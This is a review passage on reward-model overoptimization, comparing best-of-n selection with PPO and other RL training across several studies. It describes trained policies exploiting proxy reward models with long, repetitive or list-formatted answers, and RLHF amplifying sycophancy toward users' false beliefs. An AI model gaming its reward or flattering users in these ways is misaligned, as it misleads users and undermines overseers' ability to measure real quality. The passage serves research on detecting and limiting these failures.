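Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four Goodhart effects. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random noise in the proxy, which slows the rise of gold reward but doesn't reverse it. Since proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, they take the difference between the slope of proxy reward and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute γ mostly to extremal Goodhart, which is the proxy's failure on off-distribution responses. On this reading, γ is smaller for larger reward models because they are more robust.

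Causal Goodhart arises when a feature is correlated with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data.

The interpretation is plausible, but the fit doesn't establish it, because two coefficients can't distinguish between several causes that affect the curve's shape. The ten-feature example in the previous section also produces a rise and a fall, although its scoring rule contains no noise.

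The fourth effect, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. They advise caution in extrapolating their scaling laws, because the laws may no longer hold once models can do it.

A simpler reason for caution is that both formulas predict that gold reward eventually falls without limit, but the gold reward of best-of-n on a fixed set of prompts has to level off.

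The RL formula also gives odd results for repeated training. Suppose developers collect fresh preferences and train a new reward model k times during a run. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, this adds γ_RL·d·log k to gold reward. The peak of the new formula is k times as high, so ten reward models would allow ten times the improvement. According to the paper, the relationship can hold only up to some maximum k.

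### A remedy that worked better for best-of-n than for PPO

Researchers can use an ensemble of reward models to test whether a fix that works with best-of-n also works in training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the earlier setup with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter starting model, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they mislabeled 25% of the preference pairs to imitate disagreement among human judges.

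Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The last two methods are conservative because one low score can pull down the combined score of a response that the other models overrate.

Both conservative methods eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), but only reduced it in PPO without a KL penalty. With a small penalty of β = 0.01, they prevented it in PPO without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which substantially reduced gold reward. Someone who had tested the ensembles only with best-of-n would have concluded that no KL penalty was necessary.

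The benefit was also smaller after PPO than under best-of-n. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, responses selected with the ensemble's average score beat those selected with a single reward model 72% of the time under best-of-12,500. After PPO, the ensemble's win rate was 56%. With the smallest reward models, the win rate was 58% under best-of-n and 51% after PPO, and the latter is no clear improvement over a single reward model.

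Best-of-n was also a weak test for overoptimization. Coste and colleagues found the decline in gold reward hard to observe with best-of-n unless they added label noise, even though they generated and scored 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU hours. In an ensemble of five reward models, best-of-n overoptimized against some of them but not against the one with the worst validation loss.

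The study's KL scales for best-of-n and PPO aren't directly comparable. The best-of-n values come from the standard formula. The PPO values, which stayed below 150 in most runs, are half the average squared logarithm of the probability ratio. This estimate approximates KL divergence well only when the two policies are close. If the study applied it to whole responses rather than token by token, a reading of 150 would mean a true divergence of at most about 17 nats.

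The sample answers suggest that the two methods exploited the single reward models differently. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the best of 12,500 responses named the right airport and added an irrelevant, garbled remark about flights from San Francisco. The PPO policy named the same airport, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. Coste and colleagues describe the PPO answers as very long and highly repetitive, and the best-of-n answers as shorter. They print samples for only a couple of prompts, which can only illustrate the difference, but the samples fit the argument that repeated updates can build up a kind of text that one round of selection rarely finds.

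### Best-of-n and PPO on human preferences

In the experiments described so far, a gold reward model also produced the training labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data instead. They trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. They ran best-of-n up to n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue, and trained PPO policies roughly to convergence at several values of β.

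The table gives the larger reward model's average score when a single reward model guided the optimization. Only differences within a task are meaningful.

| Task and reward model | Largest best-of-n | Best PPO policy | PPO with the weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.24 | −0.40 (β = 0.1) | −1.78 (β = 0.01) |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.28 | 1.51 (β = 0.03) | 1.43 (β = 0.01) |
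| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.73 (β = 0.01) | 1.73 (β = 0.01) |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.60 | 1.43 (β = 0.1) | −0.35 (β = 0.025) |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.73 | 1.83 (β = 0.05) | 1.51 (β = 0.025) |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.81 | 2.32 (β = 0.025) | 2.25 (β = 0.01) |

Best-of-n performs fairly steadily in these experiments, while PPO can do much better or much worse. On summaries, best-of-64 beats every PPO policy with the smallest reward model, but PPO gains far more than best-of-64 with the largest. On dialogue with the smallest reward model, PPO does much better than best-of-32 at β = 0.1 but much worse at β = 0.025.

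The best-of-n results showed little sign of the collapse on summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues also scored the winning summaries with other reward models of the same size, trained on the same preferences but pretrained from different random seeds. For the smallest size, that score rose from 0.60 at n = 1 to 1.61 at n = 32 and 1.71 at n = 64. It was still rising, though it lagged behind the selecting model's own score, which reached 1.99. At n = 64 the KL divergence is at most 3.2 nats, and PPO went much further. A larger n might have revealed a decline, so the comparison mostly shows how little of PPO's range an ordinary best-of-n experiment covers.

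Ensembles again helped but did not solve the problem. On summaries, averaging five reward models of the smallest size, each with different pretraining, raised the PPO policy's score at β = 0.01 from −1.78 to −0.82. That was still well below the −0.34 that the policy trained with the ensemble scored at β = 0.03. Ensembles fail when all their members share an error. On the dialogue task, for instance, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% during training, compared with about 8% in the preference data.

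An experimenter could have spotted the habit of writing lists without training. If the starting model also wrote lists about 8% of the time, a batch of 32 responses would contain at least one list on 93% of prompts, and the experimenter could easily check whether lists scored highest unusually often. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked the habit only during PPO training, so their results don't show whether best-of-n would have revealed it.

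Evaluation with a prompted language model not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking in the PPO policies than evaluation with the larger reward model did. A gold reward model trained on the same data as the proxy can share its errors, which may make both gold-reward curves look too good.

### The same curve without a reward model

A similar curve can appear even when no reward model scores new responses. Direct alignment methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The optimal policy under KL regularization determines its own reward up to a constant, as β·log(π/π₀). These methods substitute this expression into the standard preference formula to get a training objective for the policy.

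Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. They used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary in place of gold reward. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. In many runs it peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

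The RL formula and a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these results well, with similar errors. The RL formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but that doesn't show that direct alignment follows the RL curve rather than the best-of-n curve. The two formulas are hard to tell apart near a peak, and with 256 evaluation prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

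The decline also has a different cause. PPO policies produce new responses that the reward model may overrate. Direct alignment trains on a fixed dataset, and Rafailov and colleagues argue that the data leave the policy underdetermined. Their simplest example has three possible responses and a dataset with one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that splits its probability between A and B satisfies the objective as well as one that puts nearly all of it on C, which no judge has seen. Similar gold-reward curves can come from different failures, so a matching curve is limited evidence that best-of-n and RL fail in the same way.

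### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved gold reward, but they couldn't describe the effect on the coefficients as neatly as the effect of reward-model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for it. With M preference comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward grows like

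√min(log M, K).

Aouad and colleagues treat the gold reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assume that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. Two limits apply to the gain in gold reward. First, a policy with divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). Second, the data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even a policy that always picked the best of those would gain at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the smaller limit.

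The first limit matches the initial rise in both earlier formulas, where gold reward grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The second suggests optimizing up to a divergence that grows like log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, n can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory doesn't explain overoptimization, though. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so a policy that raises average proxy reward raises average gold reward by the same amount. Gold reward in this model levels off past the limit set by the data instead of falling.

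Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For ten values of M from 600 to 300,000, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192, then fitted these maxima as a linear function of √(log M).

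The fit had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for noiseless labels and around 0.95 or 0.96 for noisy ones. It was clearly better than fits in which the gain grows with M or √M. A line in log M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. This is unsurprising because √(log M) increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, so it is nearly linear in log M. These fits test only how the height of the peak depends on M, not how gold reward changes with K.

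Aouad and colleagues report that the law also holds for policy tilting, which they describe as an idealized form of KL-regularized RL. Policy tilting involves no training. For each of 128 evaluation prompts, they took a fixed pool of 8,192 responses from the starting model and weighted each response by exp(proxy reward/β). This estimates the KL-regularized optimum from the same pool that best-of-n selects from. The estimate can't include responses outside the pool, and the divergence measured within the pool can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats.

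The fits for tilting and best-of-n were nearly identical, with R² values of 0.991 and 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noiseless labels. This supports using best-of-n to study how preference data limit the gains from reweighting responses that the starting model already produces. The comparison doesn't test whether the law holds when training updates change which responses the policy samples, and Aouad and colleagues list policy training as future work.

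## Whether a reward model's best-of-n results predict its results in training

Developers who train with RL often have several reward models to choose from, and comparing them with best-of-n takes little compute. They sample one batch of responses from the starting model, find the response to each prompt that each reward model scores highest, and choose the reward model whose top-scoring responses are best. This is less demanding than forecasting a gold-reward curve, because best-of-n and RL only have to rank the reward models in the same order. The sizes of the gains and the locations of the peaks can differ.

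### Seventeen reward models under both methods

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran 113 reward models on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, which mostly tests whether a reward model scores the one correct response above three incorrect ones. They also used each reward model to select from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average best-of-16 result was 0.87. This is often the figure developers see, but it was measured without RL.

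For RL, Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with PPO against 17 of the reward models and averaged the results of nine tests. The paper lists the best-of-16 and PPO results for each reward model, which give a correlation of 0.85. Almost all of that correlation comes from one of three reward models that they deliberately made bad by training them on preference pairs with flipped labels. It scored 20.8 under best-of-16 and 38.0 after PPO, far below all the others. The correlation falls to 0.18 without that model and to −0.54 without all three.

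Nine of the remaining 14 reward models were built on the starting model or a later version of it, and their training data included prompts like those in the PPO runs. Their best-of-16 results ranged from 48.0 to 53.8, but their PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the two had a correlation of about −0.1. The policy trained with the reward model that had the group's lowest best-of-16 result scored 60.2, slightly above the group's average.

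The other five reward models produce the negative correlation. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu 3 8B SFT but was trained differently afterward. The other two were built on the starting model but trained only on the Skywork preference dataset, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. The table compares reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. Its two columns of results use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

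| Reward model built on | Preference data | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |

With the preference data held constant, building the reward model on Llama instead of Tulu raised the best-of-16 score by one to three points but lowered the PPO score by three to six. A developer who chose the one with the highest best-of-n score from the 17 reward models would have trained a policy that scored 54.5, barely above the starting model's 54.1. The mismatch persisted when Malik and colleagues trained with a smaller KL penalty.

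Both experiments had the mismatch in origin, since the best-of-16 responses also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Llama-based reward models therefore picked well among the starting model's ordinary responses but still failed to train it. They may have lost accuracy as the policy changed, or given it too weak a signal to learn from. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The study also provides little evidence about overoptimization. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from runs with various settings, so their results don't show any decline later in training. The best-of-16 experiment also applied little optimization pressure, since its KL divergence from the original policy is at most about 1.8 nats.

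The best-of-n ranking of reward models also depends on which model writes the responses. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger models as generators, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. They settled on Tulu 3 8B SFT because its responses varied more in quality.

### Mathematics with open reward models

The rankings agreed better in Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. The starting models were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Kim and colleagues tested best-of-64 on MATH500, a set of 500 high-school problems, with 14 publicly available reward models, some of which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. They ran PPO with ten of these reward models on MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and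 nine on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The correlation between accuracy under best-of-64 and accuracy after PPO, calculated from their results, is 0.85 for each starting model. This correlation is not due to a single bad reward model. However, with only ten reward models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.96.

The differences after PPO were also small. On the mathematics model, best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 26% to 56% depending on the reward model, while accuracy after PPO ranged only from 26% to 30%. Two reward models with best-of-64 accuracies of 56.2% and 35.6% produced PPO policies that scored 29.4% and 29.2%. If a policy answers each of 500 problems once, an accuracy of 28% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so much of the ranking among the better reward models could be due to chance.

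The choice of reward models for PPO may also have mattered. Llama-3-8B-Instruct didn't reliably write solutions in separable steps, so Kim and colleagues trained it only with reward models that score whole solutions. This excluded the two reward models that did best under best-of-64. The reward models also differed in developer and base model, so the study can't separate the effect of shared origin from that of quality.

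Kim and colleagues also wanted to know whether overoptimization under best-of-n predicts the PPO results. They drew 1,024 responses per problem and fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to two curves, one for proxy reward and one for gold reward, with correctness as the gold reward. Their "degree of overoptimization" is

(area between the two curves) / (area under the gold-reward curve).

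Across reward models, this quantity explained more than 70% of the variance in accuracy after PPO. Because the quantity is calculated entirely from best-of-n data, this is further evidence that best-of-n results can predict PPO results in this setting. The study did not fit a corresponding curve for PPO, so the finding doesn't establish that both methods overoptimize in the same way.

The name "degree of overoptimization" is also misleading. If gold reward always rises half as fast as proxy reward, the area between the curves equals the area under the gold-reward curve, so the degree of overoptimization is 1. That is as high as for the worst reward model in the study, even though gold reward never falls. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish overoptimization in the usual sense from a proxy that overstates the gains.

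The study then compared 16 designs for reward model benchmarks that take little compute. The design that best matched the degree of overoptimization was not the one that best predicted PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variance in the degree of overoptimization but only 74% of the variance in PPO accuracy, while another explained over 83% of the variance in PPO accuracy. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but with ten reward models or fewer and 16 designs, a gap of this size could easily be noise.

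### Accuracy predicts best-of-n better than PPO

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models that differ only in the noise in their training labels, whereas reward models from different developers differ in many ways at once. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The starting policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and PPO had no KL penalty.

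For each pair, they optimized a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly with the same settings. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 pairs involve only ten reward models, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs.

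Best-of-n and PPO also depended on the reward model's accuracy at different levels of response quality. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n matched a response of middling gold reward with a poor one, while those for PPO matched a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimizes harder, so the policy ends up writing responses that would have ranked near the top of the starting model's, and the reward model has to judge those accurately.

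Reward models' accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with their best-of-n results on those prompts, but only 0.15 with their PPO results on them. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted the PPO results on mathematics better, though still weakly, with a correlation of 0.31. This may be because PPO updates weights that all prompts share, so errors on one kind of prompt can affect behavior on another.

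*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a later benchmark, tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users' preferences. Models' scores on it had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-n results and 0.37 with their PPO results. These correlations seem to be based on only six reward models, since all the rank correlations the paper reports are odd multiples of 1/35. With six models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant.

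### How a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy measures only how well a reward model orders responses, which is all that matters for best-of-n. With a perfectly accurate reward model, best-of-n always selects the response with the highest gold reward among the n samples. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the same reward model can still be a very poor choice for RL.

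The reason lies in the policy-gradient update. Take the simplest possible policy, which stores one adjustable number, or logit, for each response and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. Without a KL penalty, each step changes the logit of response y in proportion to

π(y)·(r(y) − average r),

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its score, and the average is over the policy's own responses. If all likely responses have nearly the same score, the second factor is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely response may have a very different score, but then the first factor is close to zero. In both cases the policy hardly changes.

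Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

with other quantities held constant. This applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward, and to language models in general, not only to the simple policy above. A small gradient at the start would not by itself prove that training is slow, since the gradient could grow quickly. The proof therefore also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small when reward variance is low.

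The following example compares two reward models, A and B, on a policy with four possible responses.

| Response | Starting probability | Gold reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | about 1/3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fair | about 1/3 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Poor | about 1/3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | one in a million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reward model A ranks every pair of responses correctly, while B swaps the order of the fair and poor responses. Under best-of-4, the average gold reward is 2.79 with A and 2.62 with B. But A's reward variance is only about a thousandth of B's. After 12 exact policy-gradient steps with a step size of 1, the average gold reward rises from 2.00 to about 2.7 with B but only to 2.03 with A. The good response reaches a probability of 80% after about 12 steps with B and roughly 450 with A.

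Both reward models use the full range from 0 to 1, so putting them on the same range wouldn't help. A much larger step size for A would help, at least in this example, where the gradient is exact. Some versions of GRPO do something similar by dividing scores by their standard deviation within each group. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up the scores can amplify noise when the gradient is estimated from samples, and in their preliminary experiments, scaling them up did not change the pattern.

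They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, with a policy-gradient method called RLOO. A strong reward model provided the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the starting model's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between gold scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. Three of the six show the contrast:

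| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the starting model's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.31 | 59% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better even than training on the uncompressed gold reward, which had a variance of 0.26. Under best-of-n, the gold reward and its compressed version would have selected the same responses, and no proxy could have beaten them.

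Across the six reward models, the increase in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training slow, and they say that accuracy can have a different relationship with reward in other sets of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

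Accuracy became more important later in training. When policies were trained on the proxies, gold reward leveled off sooner than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and in some cases it could fall. A short training run can therefore favor a reward model that the policy would exploit in a longer run.

The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, because a reward model's scores can vary widely over one policy's responses and hardly at all over another's. Razin and colleagues prove this for the simple policy, then demonstrate it with four public reward models and starting models from the Pythia and Llama families. The least accurate of the four reward models had the highest reward variance on every starting model and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but those gains did not carry over to gold reward.

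Low reward variance might explain why the Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments trained Tulu so poorly, but Malik and colleagues' results don't show whether it does. The cause matters because a policy that learns too slowly may need more training or a larger step size, while a policy that exploits its reward model needs less optimization or a better reward model.

### One preference model and several forms of sycophancy

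An average score can also hide opposite changes in different behaviors. An early case concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. They optimized responses against it with both best-of-n and RL and measured several forms of sycophancy:

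- Feedback sycophancy is giving a text more favorable comments when the user claims to like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit a belief that the user has expressed.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

As optimization increased, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because the preference model rewards many features besides agreement. The best-of-n experiments also included a control, in which the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the Claude 2 preference model's prompt. The responses it selected with this request were more truthful than those it selected without it.

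Best-of-n and RL both used the Claude 2 preference model, but they applied it to different prompts. Best-of-n selects among responses to the test question itself, so any change in sycophancy reflects how the preference model ranks those responses. RL trains on its own mix of prompts, so its effect on the test questions also depends on how that training generalizes. If the two methods changed one form of sycophancy in opposite directions, the cause could be the difference in prompts rather than the method.

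Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, remove that difference by comparing best-of-n with the exact KL-regularized optimum on a single prompt. Let g be 1 for responses that agree with the user's false belief and 0 for all others. The change in the share of agreeing responses is

best-of-n: n·Cov(g, F^(n−1))

KL-regularized optimum: Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance under the starting model and F is a response's quantile. Best-of-n increases sycophancy if agreeing responses tend to have a high F^(n−1), and the optimum increases it if they tend to have a high exp(r/β). Because F depends only on rank, the two changes can have opposite signs.

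Suppose half of the starting model's responses correct the user, with scores spread evenly between 1 and 2. The other half agree with the user. Of these, 90% score between 0 and 1, and the other 10% are so flattering that they score 12. Best-of-4 reduces the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 23%, because four samples usually include a correction and no extreme flattery. A developer who tested this reward model with best-of-4 would conclude that it discourages sycophancy. Best-of-n reduces sycophancy for every n from 2 to 13, but the KL-regularized optimum increases it at every β.

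### Choosing a reward model from best-of-n results

A very poor best-of-n result is a good reason to reject a reward model. A reward model that can't pick out the starting model's better responses probably won't teach that model to write them. The reward models with flipped labels did badly in both best-of-n and training. A moderately poor result is much weaker evidence, because some of the lower-ranked reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments trained their policies well.

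A good best-of-n result justifies shortlisting a reward model for RL if the responses come from the model the developer intends to train. Choosing among the shortlisted models requires RL training runs, especially if the reward models have different origins or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

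Besides ranking reward models, developers can use the best-of-n batch to calculate each one's reward variance. The batch already contains every reward model's scores for many responses to the same prompts, so developers only need to put the scores on a common scale, without sampling more responses. The variance could reveal that an accurate reward model is likely to train a policy slowly. It would not show how accurate the reward model will be on responses that appear only later in training.

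The rankings in these studies don't show how long a developer can safely train. Two reward models could produce equally good policies at their best checkpoints, but gold reward could collapse soon afterwards under one and stay level under the other. Developers have to keep measuring gold reward during the RL run to find out.

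## Training experiments on whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model

In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is right, so researchers can train on correctness instead of a learned score. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the proxy reward matches the gold reward except when the model reaches a correct answer by a lucky guess. Experiments on these tasks can therefore test whether RL reaches responses that best-of-n selection misses, without reward errors distorting the result.

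### Pass@k as a measure of what selection can reach

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate of its pass@k for any k up to n is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

If a reward model never made mistakes, the accuracy of best-of-k would equal pass@k, the highest accuracy that any way of choosing among k answers can reach. Pass@k therefore measures how many problems have a correct answer within the starting model's effective support. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of pass@k for graded rewards called max@K, which is the expected highest reward among K samples. If a reward model provides the rewards, max@K is the average proxy reward of best-of-K.

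If RL only makes the starting model's correct answers more frequent, the trained model should be ahead with one attempt per task (k = 1) and lose its lead as k grows. Testing this requires a large k. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. But a model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all 16 attempts 72% of the time, so RL may only have made existing answers more frequent.

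### Evidence that training concentrates on answers already within reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the pass@k curves of trained models and their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model's pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

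The starting model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole curve above the starting model's.

Lucky guesses explain some, but not all, of the starting models' success at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one on 64% of problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore argues that pass@k can mislead on tasks with numerical answers. However, Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess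 almost never passes all the tests.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled responses to two AIME problems and measured perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's responses were about as predictable under the starting model as the most predictable of the starting model's own responses. But an average can hide a few unlikely tokens. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token response have a probability of 1% instead of nearly 100%, perplexity rises by less than 5%, but the response becomes 10^20 times less likely.

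Changing a few tokens can produce most of the accuracy gain from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the starting model's, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the starting model to begin with the word "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Sharpening the starting model in the literal sense, by making its likelier responses even more likely, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

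### How real the crossings are

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether the crossings could be due to chance. The test requires the trained model to have a significant lead at some small k and a significant deficit at a larger one. Only one of nine public models evaluated at the usual limits on response length passed, and it no longer passed after a correction for multiple tests.

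The length limit matters because starting models often write longer answers, so more of their answers get cut off. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the curves did not cross at a limit of about 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 was significant. On 1,060 new competition problems with the highest limit, the curves crossed for two 1.5-billion-parameter models but not for two 7-billion-parameter models. The task matters too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that RL expanded what models could solve on a type of logic puzzle at both sizes tested, while on AIME the curves crossed for the 7-billion-parameter model but not for the 32-billion-parameter one.

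Yang also ran GRPO four times from one starting model and measured pass@k up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four trained models fell behind the starting model at a k of around 200 and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems, though only one of the four crossings passed the test. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described does occur, but it is small in these runs and some models don't show it.

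The net difference between two curves also conceals gains. Each of the two trained models whose curves crossed the starting model's on the competition problems never solved 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 128 attempts. On those problems, the trained model usually repeated the same wrong answer. But Yang's figures imply that each trained model also solved about a dozen problems on which the starting model had failed 128 times. Someone worried about exploits needs to know about those dozen, whatever the model lost elsewhere. They don't prove that training created anything new, because a starting model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will still fail 128 times in a row more than a quarter of the time.

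Zhou (2026) suggests in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the losses occur because rare correct answers seldom appear in the small groups of responses that RL samples, so they can disappear before training reinforces them. Keeping the model close to its starting distribution on prompts with too few successes improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k over ordinary GRPO.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports that training raised a small model's pass@256 on grade-school problems from 94.5% to 96.9%, but still calls the effect sharpening. For predicting RL from best-of-n, the definition matters less than whether RL can make a response common when selection practically never finds it.

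### Tasks the starting model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of programming tasks called DELTA. In one family of tasks, the model must write programs in an invented language that accept or reject robots according to the colored tape each robot carries. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test problems at pass@128. GRPO training that rewarded only programs that passed every test made no progress, as expected from the outcome-reward barrier.

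Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages. In the first, the reward was the share of tests a program passed. This reward leveled off after about 100 steps, with fully correct programs still extremely rare. In the second, they used the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved 100% of the test problems.

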